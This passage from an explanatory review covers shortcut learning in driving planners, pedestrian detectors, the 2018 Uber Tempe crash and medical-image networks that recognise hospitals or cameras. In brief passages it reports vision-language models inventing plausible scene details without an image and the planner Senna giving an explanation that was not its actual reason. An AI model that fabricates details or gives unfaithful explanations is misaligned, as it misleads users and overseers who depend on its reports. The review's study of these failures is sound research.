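CausalVAD requires retraining, so it cannot show what an existing planner relies on. *CADET* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) checks a finished planner by removing one detected object at a time from its internal description of the scene and measuring how far the planned path moves. It flags objects whose removal moves the path a lot but which, judging by their position, speed and type, could not physically affect the car. In the planner SparseDrive, relevant road users had 9.5 times as much influence on average as irrelevant ones, but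 in some scenes an irrelevant one moved the path as much as a relevant one. Suppressing the flagged objects changed the standard nuScenes scores by less than 0.1 metres, so those scores would not have revealed the problem. The physical test can wrongly treat an object as irrelevant, such as a parked van beside the road that matters because someone might step out from behind it.

None of the experiments described here tested a commercial vehicle. The evidence on stopping and target points comes from a simulator, and the evidence on ego status from recorded drives. Guo and colleagues work at a research institute of the carmaker Geely, but they used recorded drives to audit a published research planner. Codevilla and colleagues noted in 2019 that industry used modular systems, with separate components for perception and control, and these may not share the weaknesses of a network that learns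 the whole task by imitation. To judge commercial systems that do learn by imitation, outsiders would need to know whether the planner receives the car's speed or past path, how its makers counteract copying, and how it performs in closed-loop tests.

### Plausible answers without an image

Some newer driving systems use vision-language models, which can also describe a scene and explain a decision in words. In *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025) tested whether the models' answers depend on the image. Their benchmark, DriveBench, has 20,498 question-answer pairs and 19,200 images from recorded drives. The questions concern what is in the scene, what other road users will do, and what the car should do. The researchers tested 12 models with clean images, with images degraded in 15 ways, such as by fog, camera failure or transmission errors, and with no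 image.

Without an image, the models scored about as well as with clean images. They often made up plausible details instead of reporting that there was no image. When Xie and colleagues asked directly about damage to an image, the models recognized it to some extent, but they did not mention it otherwise.

Xie and colleagues blame the existing datasets and scoring methods as well as the models. In the dataset from which they built DriveBench, "going straight" was the right answer to 78.6% of the multiple-choice questions about the car's next movement, so a model could score well by always choosing it. The same imbalance helped Ego-MLP. Xie and colleagues resampled the questions to balance the answers better. For longer answers, common scoring methods compare the wording with a reference answer or use another language model to grade the answer, and a sensible but general statement about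 driving can score well with either method.

Similar scores with and without images do not prove that a model ignores the images, because its answers might differ even if it gets about the same number right. GPT-4o's errors are more direct evidence that it relied on a misleading visual cue. In some pictures, it judged which way a pedestrian or car was turning from the pedestrian's or car's position in the frame instead of the direction it faced. Xie and colleagues favoured questions that GPT-4o could answer correctly from a single image, so the benchmark may underrepresent harder scenes.

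A model can act safely and give a plausible explanation that is not the reason for its action. Tang and colleagues show a scene in which another car cuts in and Senna, a planner with a vision-language model, slows down safely. Its explanation cites low clearance under an overpass, a problem that did not exist. This is a single example, but a test that checked only the car's movement would have counted it as a success. Vision-language models have since improved results in closed-loop tests. According to *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026), it is unclear whether these gains come from causal reasoning or from shortcuts in the language, because standard driving scores cannot separate the two.

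## Pedestrians that detection systems miss

A planner can avoid only the people that the vehicle has detected, so researchers have tested whether detectors find some groups of pedestrians less often than others. The usual measure is the miss rate, the share of labelled pedestrians for whom a detector produces no box that fits well enough:

miss rate = missed pedestrians ÷ (missed pedestrians + detected pedestrians)

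A group disparity in miss rates need not come from an unintended feature.

### Skin tone and the fit of the box

*Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* (Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern, 2019) compared how well object detectors find lighter- and darker-skinned people in BDD100K, a collection of driving images from New York and the San Francisco Bay Area. The images came with boxes around people but no information about skin, so the researchers asked workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to classify cropped pictures of pedestrians. The workers used the Fitzpatrick scale, which doctors introduced to predict how easily skin burns in sunlight, and could choose types 1 to 3 (lighter), types 4 to 6 (darker), "cannot tell" or "not a person".

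Small pictures were too hard to label, and even the same annotator gave different answers on different occasions. Wilson and colleagues therefore kept only boxes of at least 10,000 pixels, for instance 50 wide and 200 high. In the training images, at least two of three workers agreed on the skin tone of 3,513 people, 2,724 lighter and 789 darker. The researchers themselves labelled the 487 people in the validation images, 387 with lighter skin and 100 with darker skin, and ran their main tests on these images.

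The tests covered Faster R-CNN and Mask R-CNN, two widely used detectors, each with four different convolutional networks for extracting image features. All eight versions were trained on COCO, a dataset of everyday photographs. The table gives their average precision for detecting people.

| People tested | Required IoU | Lighter skin | Darker skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.5 | 92.0 | 91.4 |
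| All | 0.75 | 67.1 | 55.9 |
| Without partly hidden people | 0.5 | 94.9 | 94.8 |
| Without partly hidden people | 0.75 | 74.6 | 62.1 |

The gap almost disappears at the looser requirement, an IoU of 0.5. Suppose a detector draws a box of the right size, 50 by 200 pixels, but 10 pixels too far to one side. Its IoU is 0.67, so it counts as correct at 0.5 and wrong at 0.75. The detectors seem to have found both groups about equally often but drawn less accurate boxes around darker-skinned people. A vehicle can still use an inaccurate box to register that someone is there, but a misplaced lower edge could distort its estimate of the person's distance.

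Wilson and colleagues tested several possible causes of the gap. Partly hidden people do not explain it, since leaving them out widened it from 11.2 to 12.5 points. To examine the time of day, they used a Faster R-CNN trained on BDD100K. By day it scored 63.9 for lighter skin and 58.4 for darker skin at the stricter requirement. At night it scored higher for darker skin, 53.2 against 41.7, but the night images contained only 15 darker-skinned people, too few to conclude much.

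They also tested whether the gap came from the training data, which contained about 3.5 times as many lighter-skinned people. Because the loss function adds up errors over all examples, the larger group has more influence on it. Multiplying the loss for darker-skinned people by three raised the detector's score for both groups, from 59.8 to 63.4 for lighter skin and from 53.5 to 58.3 for darker skin. But the gap shrank only from 6.3 to 5.1 points, and a weight of ten did no better, so unequal weight in the loss explains little of the gap.

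Differences in labelling may explain some of the remaining gap. Wilson and colleagues note that a "person" box in BDD100K often includes an umbrella or suitcase, whereas COCO treats these as separate objects. A detector trained on COCO might then draw a box that is too small by BDD100K's standard. If one group carried more luggage in these pictures, the detector would score lower on that group for a reason unrelated to skin tone. The same Faster R-CNN design had a gap of 9.5 points when trained on COCO and 6.3 when trained on BDD100K, which fits this explanation but leaves most of the gap unexplained.

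The sample was also small. The researchers calculated that a score based on 100 people could be off by 17 points, and that confirming a true gap of 5 points would take about 12,000 lighter-skinned and 4,000 darker-skinned people. They also found the gap in the larger training set, which makes chance a less likely explanation. The agreement between the eight detectors is weaker evidence than it seems, because all eight ran on the same 487 people.

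### A conclusion that changed between versions

In *Unveiling the Blind Spots* (later retitled *Bias Behind the Wheel*), Li, Sarro and colleagues (2023) ran a larger study of age, sex and skin tone. They tested four general detectors and four designed for pedestrians on 8,311 street images from European and American cities. Two annotators labelled 20,115 people as adults or children and 16,070 as male or female, and a third person settled disagreements. The 3,513 skin-tone labels were those Wilson and colleagues had published for their training images, so this part of the research is not independent of their study.

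The first version reported that the detectors missed, on average, 38.6% of darker-skinned people and 31.1% of lighter-skinned people. King's College London's announcement, *Driverless cars worse at detecting children and darker skinned pedestrians say scientists*, reported this conclusion and also stated that low contrast and low brightness made the difference much larger.

Nearly all of the 7.5-point gap came from two detectors, YOLOX (30.7 points) and RetinaNet (28.0 points). The average gap for the other six was only 0.2 points. YOLOX and RetinaNet also had the same miss rate for darker-skinned people, exactly 38.78%, which is an odd coincidence for two different designs.

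In the revised study, the average skin-tone gap across all eight detectors is 0.44 points, which Li and colleagues do not consider large. The introduction to *Unveiling the Blind Spots* still lists skin tone among the significant biases, just before giving the new figure. The effect of contrast also disappeared, with the average gap staying below one point at all three contrast levels and changing direction between them. The miss rates for children are identical in both versions for the four pedestrian detectors but differ for all four general ones, which suggests that Li and colleagues reran or rescored the general detectors.

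The table gives the revised miss rates for images without rain.

| Detector | Adults | Children | Lighter skin | Darker skin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOX | 10.5% | 40.0% | 4.2% | 3.5% |
| RetinaNet | 12.5% | 40.7% | 6.6% | 3.8% |
| Faster R-CNN | 4.4% | 23.1% | 4.6% | 2.6% |
| Cascade R-CNN | 4.5% | 23.8% | 3.9% | 2.6% |
| ALFNet | 25.0% | 47.3% | 34.9% | 36.9% |
| CSP | 26.9% | 44.1% | 53.1% | 57.0% |
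| MGAN | 26.5% | 41.1% | 44.7% | 47.8% |
| PRNet | 33.2% | 53.6% | 52.0% | 52.9% |
| Average | 17.9% | 39.2% | 25.5% | 25.9% |

All four general detectors missed lighter-skinned people slightly more often than darker-skinned people, and all four pedestrian detectors did the reverse. Li and colleagues required an IoU above 0.5, and Wilson and colleagues had also found almost no gap at a similar threshold. The two studies therefore agree that there is almost no skin-tone gap in whether detectors find people at all. Neither study covers distant pedestrians, for whom poor contrast might matter most, because annotators could not judge skin tone in small pictures.

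The conclusion about age hardly changed. Over all images, the gap between children and adults was 19.7 points in the first version and 20.1 in the revision. In the revision it was also larger at night (25.5 points) than by day (22.5).

In both versions of Li and colleagues' paper, the average miss rate was about one percentage point higher for women than for men. In the first version, the detectors missed men and women equally often by day, but at night they missed 40.1% of women and 36.6% of men. Li and colleagues still report in the revision that darkness makes the detectors worse at finding women in particular. Clothing might contribute, as might differences in how far away men and women appear in the night images, but the miss rates alone cannot establish a cause.

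### Why detectors miss children

Children are smaller than adults, so at the same distance they cover fewer pixels, and detectors generally have more trouble with small objects. Li and colleagues found that both children and missed pedestrians tended to have small bounding boxes.

Differences in size alone could produce a gap as large as the one reported between children and adults. Suppose, as an invented example, that a detector misses 50% of small pedestrians and 10% of large ones, whatever their age. If 80% of the children in the images are small but only 30% of the adults are, it will miss 42% of the children (0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10%) and 22% of the adults (0.3 × 50% + 0.7 × 10%), a gap of 20 points.

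Li and colleagues checked whether the gap arose because their test images included only 591 children, compared with 19,524 adults. They randomly discarded adults until a fifth remained, and the gap persisted. But a random fifth of the adults has about the same mix of sizes as the whole group, so this check can't show whether size explains the gap. It also left the detectors' training data unchanged, and a shortage of children there might be part of the cause.

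A better comparison would pair each child with adults whose bounding boxes are equally tall in pixels, in images from the same camera with similar brightness and contrast. The same parts of the body would also need to be hidden in each pair, since a parked car covers more of a child than of an adult. If the detection gap vanished, differences in apparent size, image conditions and visible body parts would be enough to explain it. If it remained, the cause might be body proportions, too few children in the training data or an unintended feature.

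Pedestrians are also worth matching by posture. Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, tested eight detectors on 194,909 pedestrians in images from 31 European cities. They used the labelled positions of 17 points on the body, such as knees and elbows, to work out each person's posture. The detectors more often missed people with parallel legs, straight elbows or their side to the camera. Missing people seen from the side is worrying because someone crossing in front of a vehicle usually appears that way.

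Miss rates rose more when ankles and knees were hidden than when heads were. The detector ALFNet's miss rate was 28.7 percentage points higher when the left ankle was hidden than when it was visible. For the nose, the difference was 4.4 points. These figures do not prove that ALFNet relies on ankles, because an ankle is often hidden by a car or another person that covers much of the lower body, while a nose can be hidden just because someone is facing away. To test the effect of the ankle itself, researchers would have to cover equally large parts of the leg, chest and head in otherwise identical pictures.

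The result also depends on the confidence threshold for counting a detection. ALFNet missed 7.2% of pedestrians when every box counted and 60.6% when only boxes with a confidence of at least 0.75 did. Cascade R-CNN had the smallest differences between postures, and its miss rate rose only from 1.2% to 10.8%. A comparison of children with adults should therefore cover several thresholds, including the one the vehicle uses.

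Pedestrians matched by size in the image can still differ in position. The camera from the earlier distance examples had a focal length of 720 pixels and stood 1.65 metres above the road. In its images, an adult 1.75 metres tall is 42 pixels high at 30 metres, and a child 1.2 metres tall is also 42 pixels high at about 21 metres. The adult's feet appear 40 pixels below the horizon and the child's 58. If a detector has learned how tall people usually are at each position in the image, the child will look too short for a person there. That would be an unintended feature, and matching by size would not control for it.

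Researchers could edit images to test whether detectors miss children partly because of learned expectations about where people of each size appear. Van Dijk and de Croon similarly pasted cars into images to separate the effects of size and position. Researchers could move a cut-out child up and down the image without resizing it, or shrink an adult to a child's height while leaving the feet in place. If detection changed with position while the number of pixels stayed the same, these expectations would explain at least part of the gap in detection between children and adults. Researchers would also need control edits to rule out errors caused by pasting.

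Even if size explained the gap in detection between children and adults, the gap would still be harmful, because a vehicle meets both at the same distances. Comparing children and adults at the same distance measures the difference in risk, and comparing those who occupy the same number of pixels helps to find its cause. The distinction between risk and cause also applies to unequal error rates in medical diagnosis.

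A vehicle must also give way to the pedestrians it detects. *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding* (2026) introduces tests of whether vehicles controlled by language models or vision-language models give way to some people more readily than others, and reports that they can take on human drivers' biases. It cites earlier research in which Black pedestrians waited about 30% longer than White pedestrians for human drivers to let them cross. Such a disparity could persist even if the vehicle detected everyone equally well.

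### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test vehicle operated by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a 49-year-old woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a road at a place without a crosswalk. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, reconstructs the crash from the vehicle's recordings.

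The vehicle, a modified Volvo, used cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser light. Its software classified each detected object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". It then predicted the object's path from its earlier positions and a goal typical of its class. For a car in a traffic lane, the goal was normally to continue along that lane. The software assigned no goal to objects classified as "other" and treated them as stationary.

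Whenever the software reclassified an object, it stopped using that object's tracking history. Suppose a woman walks 1.4 metres in one second. A computer can calculate her speed from her two positions and predict that she will walk another 1.4 metres in the next second. If it discards the first position, it can't tell from the remaining one whether she is moving.

The software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but changed its classification of her repeatedly.

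| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the Volvo |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the Volvo's lane |
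| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the Volvo's lane and on a collision course |

The software did not predict that she would cross the road until she was almost in front of the vehicle. When it classified her the same way for long enough to build up a short history, it predicted that she would travel along the left lane, as a car or bicycle normally would. It planned to steer around her 1.5 seconds before impact, but by 1.2 seconds this was no longer possible.

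Uber's driving system then waited a second before doing anything. Uber had programmed this delay, called action suppression, to keep false alarms from making the vehicle brake violently. The delay applied whenever avoiding a collision would take braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or braking that built up faster than 5 metres per second cubed. At that rate, the brakes would need 1.4 seconds to reach 7 metres per second squared, which was longer than the time left before the collision.

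If the software still could not avoid a collision within these limits after the delay, it was designed to sound an alarm and slow the car gradually rather than brake fully to soften the impact. The alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before the crash, and the Volvo hit the woman at 39 miles per hour. If the car had braked at 7 metres per second squared from the moment the software recognised the emergency, with the brakes taking full effect at once, the impact speed would have been about 18 miles per hour by simple arithmetic.

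A human operator sat behind the wheel to intervene in such cases. She had been looking down toward her phone for five of the six seconds before the crash. The NTSB determined that the probable cause was her failure to monitor the road and the driving system. It said contributing factors included Uber's inadequate risk assessment and operator supervision, the impaired pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

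### Programmed rules and learned behaviour

Much of the software's failure came from rules that programmers had written. These rules discarded an object's tracking history when its classification changed, treated unknown objects as stationary and delayed emergency braking. Uber had also set Volvo's own emergency braking to switch off whenever the automated system was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, assuming perfect sensors. Its braking system avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three.

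The software also assigned no goal to pedestrians who were away from a crosswalk. It could still predict from their speed that they would cross, but only if it continuously classified them as pedestrians, which it never did in this case. Operators told investigators that they routinely encountered people crossing outside crosswalks, so Uber could have anticipated this.

After the crash, Uber changed these rules. The software now kept an object's history when its class changed, and could assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing the road at any point. Uber also removed the one-second delay. In Uber's simulation, newer software braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the crash. But that software also recognised the woman as a pedestrian from 88 metres away, so the simulation does not show how much the new rules would have helped if the software had still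 misclassified her.

A learned feature might have contributed to the unstable classification. The bicycle could have made the woman look less like a pedestrian, much as a stroller's handles seem to have led a segmentation network to label the person pushing it as a rider. Darkness or her position in the road might also have played a part. The NTSB describes the sensors used for classification and the priority among them, but not which patterns in their data produced each class.

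The published timeline cannot establish whether the absence of a crosswalk affected the classifier. The NTSB's report states that the system never classified the woman as a pedestrian, or correctly predicted her path, because she was crossing where there was no crosswalk and the design did not consider jaywalkers. This may suggest that a network had learned to use crosswalks as evidence of pedestrians. However, the report also says that the system assigned no goal to pedestrians outside crosswalks when it predicted their paths. Path prediction came after classification, so this rule explains the wrong path but not the wrong class.

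Investigators would need the raw sensor data, the exact version of the network in the vehicle, and its score for every class at each moment to attribute a crash to a learned feature. The Tempe timeline gives only the class the software chose. With the network and the raw data, they could rerun the scene with the bicycle removed, the lighting changed or a crosswalk added, without changing the woman's movement. If removing the bicycle produced a stable "pedestrian" label and control edits of the same size did not, the bicycle would be a likely cause of the misclassification.

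They would also need the training images and labels to find out whether people pushing bicycles were rare or inconsistently labelled, and records of similar encounters in which the vehicle classified people correctly. Finally, they would have to run a simulation with the corrected label and the original software, rules unchanged, to determine whether the vehicle would have braked in time. The company would have to preserve the software as it was on the day of the crash, since later updates can change both the network and the rules.

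## Chest X-ray networks that recognise the hospital

Medical images differ between hospitals for reasons unrelated to disease, including the machines used, how technicians position patients, and how software compresses and brightens the images. If a disease is also more common among one hospital's patients than another's, a network can lower its training loss by recognising the hospital. The hospital is then a confounder, because it is associated with both the look of the image and the label.

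### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) compared how well a pneumonia classifier performed at the hospitals that supplied its training data and at other hospitals. The study used 158,323 frontal chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital and a hospital network in Indiana. The share labelled as pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% in Indiana.

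They trained DenseNet-121, a standard convolutional network, on NIH images, on Mount Sinai images, and on both together. They put all of each patient's NIH or Mount Sinai images in either the training set or the test set, so that recognising a patient could not improve the test results. They used the Indiana images only for external testing. The table gives the AUC for pneumonia.

| Training images | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both, pooled | Tested on Indiana |
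|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The networks trained at one hospital did significantly worse at the other. Their scores on images from Indiana were not significantly lower than at the hospital where they were trained, but only 39 of the Indiana images showed pneumonia, too few to detect a moderate drop.

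The network in the bottom row scored an AUC of 0.931 on the pooled test, but only 0.733 and 0.805 when Zech and colleagues tested the two hospitals separately. AUC compares every positive image with every negative one. Many pairs in the pooled test consist of one image from each hospital, and a network can rank such a pair correctly by recognising where the images came from, which doesn't help when both images come from the same hospital.

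Zech and colleagues also considered using the network for screening, with a threshold set to catch about 95% of pneumonia cases in each test set. The network correctly cleared 70.6% of the images without pneumonia in the pooled test, but only 23.0% in Indiana. A hospital that relied on the pooled result would expect false alarms for about three in ten images without pneumonia and get them for nearly eight in ten. Still, the network trained on both hospitals had the highest AUC of the three networks in Indiana, so pooling the data mainly exaggerated how well the network would do elsewhere.

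### Predicting pneumonia from the hospital alone

The numbers of images at the two hospitals are enough to explain why recognising the hospital helps.

| Hospital | With pneumonia | Without pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai | 14,515 | 27,881 |
| NIH | 1,353 | 110,767 |

A rule that ignores the lungs and gives all Mount Sinai images one score and all NIH images a lower one would detect pneumonia with an AUC of about 0.86. Mount Sinai supplied 91% of the images with pneumonia but only 20% of the others. In 73% of random pairs of one positive and one negative image, the positive is therefore from Mount Sinai and the negative from NIH, and the rule ranks them correctly. In another 25%, both images come from the same hospital, and the tie counts as half, which gives 0.73 + 0.13 = 0.86. Zech and colleagues got 0.861 when they applied such a rule to the pooled test set.

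A network can use anything that identifies the hospital, including the scanner, the image processing and the laterality token, a small metal marker that technicians place in the picture to show left or right. Zech and colleagues trained another network to name the hospital, and it correctly identified 99.95% of NIH images, 99.98% of Mount Sinai images and 95.59% of Indiana images. The tokens strongly influenced the network, but covering them would not have hidden the hospital. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions per image were each enough to identify NIH with at least 95% certainty.

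A network trained and tested at a single hospital can have the same problem. At Mount Sinai, a network identified whether portable X-rays came from the inpatient wards or the emergency department, with no errors in 6,254 test images. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%). The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the hospital stored the emergency department's images with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed this only when they later looked through the images by hand.

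### Changing how common pneumonia is at each hospital

A network can identify the hospital, but the pneumonia classifier may not do so. To test whether it does, Zech and colleagues drew five groups of 20,000 patients, each with half its patients from each hospital. In every group, 5% of patients had pneumonia, but the researchers varied how the cases were divided between the hospitals. They trained a network on each group. The third column below is the AUC of a rule that uses only the hospital, calculated from the rates in the first two columns.

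| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUC from hospital alone | AUC on both hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the label, the better the network did on new images from the same hospitals. When pneumonia was equally common at each hospital, the network did about as well on images from Indiana as on new images from the hospitals it was trained on. This is good evidence that the network used the hospital to predict pneumonia, since the groups had the same size and overall rate of pneumonia.

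The evidence that unequal rates made the network worse in Indiana is weaker. All four unequal groups gave a lower AUC there than the equal one, but the margins of error are wide because there were only 39 positive images. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.552 to 0.730 for the lowest AUC and from 0.645 to 0.819 for the highest.

The hospitals also differed in their labelling standards and patients. At Mount Sinai, an image counted as positive if the radiologist's report mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, a looser standard than at the other two. Most Mount Sinai images came from inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, while all the Indiana patients were outpatients. Such differences could lower a network's score on another hospital's images even if it had not learned a shortcut. They probably had little effect in this experiment, because they were also present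 in the group with equal pneumonia rates, where the AUC hardly fell.

### COVID-19 detectors with separate sources for sick and healthy

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several research groups trained detectors on chest X-rays in which all the positive images came from one set of sources and all the negatives from another. Any systematic difference between the sources predicts the label perfectly in such data. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such a detector to find out what it had learned.

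The first dataset followed common practice by combining 408 positive images, taken from figures in scientific publications and other online sources, with 112,120 negative images from NIH. The second was meant to be better, because its 1,596 positive and 96,270 negative images all came from the Valencia region of Spain. However, its negative images came from one hospital and its positive images from several, and the two groups covered different periods.

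In *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI*, DeGrave (2024) reports that a network trained on the first dataset had an AUC of 0.992 on new images from the same sources and 0.76 on the Valencia images. A network trained on the Valencia images fell from 0.995 to 0.70 when tested on the first dataset. Since random scoring gives an AUC of 0.5, the first network lost about half of its advantage over chance and the second lost about 60%. Nine other network designs, including three that researchers had built or adapted for COVID-19, also did much worse on the external images.

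An external test can show that performance drops but not why. Published figures may show unusually clear cases. The Valencia labels came from laboratory tests, and an infected person can have a normal X-ray. To check whether this difference explained the drop, DeGrave and colleagues repeated the test, counting a Valencia image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, and performance still dropped.

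To find out which features the networks used, they made attribution maps with a method called Expected Gradients. It scores pixel i of an X-ray x as

φᵢ(x) = average of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) ÷ ∂xᵢ

Here x′ is a COVID-negative X-ray from the training data, α is a random number between 0 and 1, and f is the network's output. The derivative measures how strongly the output responds to pixel i in a blend of the two X-rays. A pixel therefore scores high if it differs from the reference images and the network is sensitive to it. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, where signs of COVID-19 appear. They also highlighted laterality markers, the image edges, the diaphragm and arrows that publishers had drawn on figures.

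The researchers then tested what the maps had suggested by swapping the markers between one positive and one negative X-ray. The negative image's output, in log odds, rose from −13.86 to −0.01, raising the predicted probability of COVID-19 from about one in a million to about 50%. The positive image's output fell from 10.00 to 4.37, which is still a probability of almost 99%, so the output did not depend on the marker alone. Only four of 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size raised the negative image's output more. DeGrave repeated the marker swap on a random sample of images and again found that the markers affected the output.

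DeGrave and colleagues also used generated images as evidence. They trained a CycleGAN, a system in which some networks alter images and others learn to distinguish the altered images from real ones. One network learned to make negative X-rays look positive, and another learned the reverse. To discourage unnecessary changes, training penalised the networks if converting an image there and back did not restore the original. The system made the lungs more or less opaque, as a radiologist would expect, but it also added or removed markers and changed the brightness of the image borders.

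These changes show differences between the two sources, but a given classifier might not use them. To check, the researchers ran their classifiers on the generated images, and the classifiers usually gave them the new label. Because the CycleGAN changed both the lungs and the markers, that result alone doesn't show how much each contributed. The marker exchange is better evidence on that point, but the generated images showed differences that nobody had thought to test.

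DeGrave removed the markers by cropping the training images to the central 75%, but the retrained network did no better on external images. It could probably still tell the sources apart by other features, such as the size of the lungs in the frame or fine texture. *Mask of Truth* reports tests on medical images with different parts hidden. The AUC gave strong evidence of shortcut learning in chest X-rays but no sign of it in glaucoma detection from photographs of the eye.

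The external AUC of 0.76 may not be due to signs of COVID-19 either. In both datasets, a larger share of men than women had the disease, and the same network design could learn to identify a patient's sex with an AUC above 0.9 on external images. A network could therefore use sex as a cue in both datasets without its score dropping. The same would apply to a cue that results from medical practice everywhere, such as a chest drain. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the networks' performance came from signs of COVID-19. This is plausible, but they did not measure how much each cue contributed, so the share is uncertain.

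Better-matched data helped more than cropping. DeGrave trained the network on a third dataset, whose positive and negative images came from the same hospitals over the same period. This dataset had only about a twentieth as many images as the Valencia dataset, but training on it raised the AUC on the first dataset from 0.70 to 0.80. Later work also suggests that a dataset's source matters. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* tests whether a single chosen property, such as sharpness or contrast, is enough to separate the positive from the negative images in a dataset. Both properties were shortcuts in COVIDx, a public dataset made by computer scientists, but not in three datasets compiled by medical professionals.

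### Beer, refried beans and knee X-rays

Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) trained networks to predict from knee X-rays whether patients avoided refried beans or beer. An X-ray could not plausibly show either habit, whereas a high score for COVID-19 is at least believable because the disease affects the lungs. The more than 25,000 images came from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a US research project. According to Health Imaging's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability*, the networks were ResNet18, a small convolutional design, and the AUC was 0.63 for beans and 0.73 for beer.

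Neither score is high, but the researchers ruled out chance as the explanation, according to Popular Science's *AI thought knee X-rays could tell if you drink beer*. They wrote that the models "are not uncovering a hidden truth about beans or beer".

The same group had already described a potential shortcut in predicting patients' outcomes from X-rays, in *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis* (Koback, Hill and colleagues, 2024). The clinic is one possible source of the information about beans and beer, as the hospital was for pneumonia. Suppose 60% of the patients at one clinic avoided refried beans and 30% did at another clinic of the same size. Knowing only the clinic would give an AUC of 0.65, slightly more than the network achieved. One of the researchers told Healthcare in Europe that the networks could also learn to predict the year of an X-ray. Eating habits may change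 over the years, so the year is another possible source.

Some of the information may come from the knee itself. Men have larger bones on average and may drink more beer, so a network could predict beer drinking partly from bone size, even though beer doesn't cause the difference in size.

This matters because researchers sometimes report that a network can find something in an image that doctors cannot. DeGrave gives the example of predicting a patient's sex from photographs of the retina, which ophthalmologists find difficult. Networks can also predict patients' race from X-rays. Such a prediction may reveal an unknown biological sign, but in the knee study a network also beat chance on a question with no plausible biological answer. An AUC of 0.65 for a supposed new sign would mean little if the same network, trained on the same images, reached 0.63 when predicting whether patients eat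 refried beans.

A claim that a network has found a new medical sign would be more convincing if its predictions also worked among patients of the same sex and similar age, X-rayed at the same clinic, on the same machine and in the same period. Researchers could also train the network to predict something an X-ray should not reveal, such as a food preference, to measure how much it can predict from confounders alone. An attribution map is not enough to support the claim. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* points out that Hill and colleagues' predictions also came with saliency maps, which were spurious.

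### Networks that identify the camera

Ordinary photographs contain traces similar to those that distinguish hospitals in X-rays. *Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues, 2026) studied vision encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of numbers for other programs to use. A probe trained on these numbers could often determine the camera's make and how strongly software had compressed the picture, although a person would rarely notice either.

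Stojnić and colleagues suspected that encoders learn these traces because the traces help predict what a picture shows. For instance, in a large collection of captioned web images, photographs of football tend to be taken at longer focal lengths than photographs of plots of land. To test this explanation, they recompressed ImageNet photographs with 22 different JPEG settings and assigned one setting to each class of object. They then varied the share of images that followed the assignment, much as Zech and colleagues varied the rate of pneumonia.

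The more strongly compression was linked to class, the easier it was to identify the compression from the encoder's output. Accuracy rose on test images with the same link, but when the link was strong, it fell on the original test images. Other properties, such as the camera's make and aperture, also became easier to identify, even though the researchers had not tied them to any class. A network that learns to use one kind of trace may therefore become sensitive to others.

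They also measured whether these traces interfere with recognising objects. In one test, a picture shared its compression setting with pictures of the same class, and in the other, with pictures of different classes. If compression had no effect, accuracy would be the same in both tests, but the difference grew as the link in the training data became stronger.

The experiments did not include medical images, but they may be relevant to them. Zech and colleagues and DeGrave and colleagues both started from networks already trained on ImageNet, as is common in medical imaging. Such a network may already be somewhat sensitive to cameras and compression, which would make it easier for it to learn the traces a hospital leaves in its images. None of these studies tested this. The most effective remedy that Stojnić and colleagues tried during training was to vary the colours of the training pictures,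 blur them and convert some to grey. This may suit X-rays less well, because they are already grey and blurring them could hide fine signs of disease.

### Medical questions without the image

Newer medical systems are often vision-language models, also called multimodal models, which can also use unintended features in the wording of a question and its possible answers. In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested six such models on multiple-choice questions from two medical journals, the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) and *JAMA*. Each question had a short patient description and at least one image, and the researchers asked it with and without the images.

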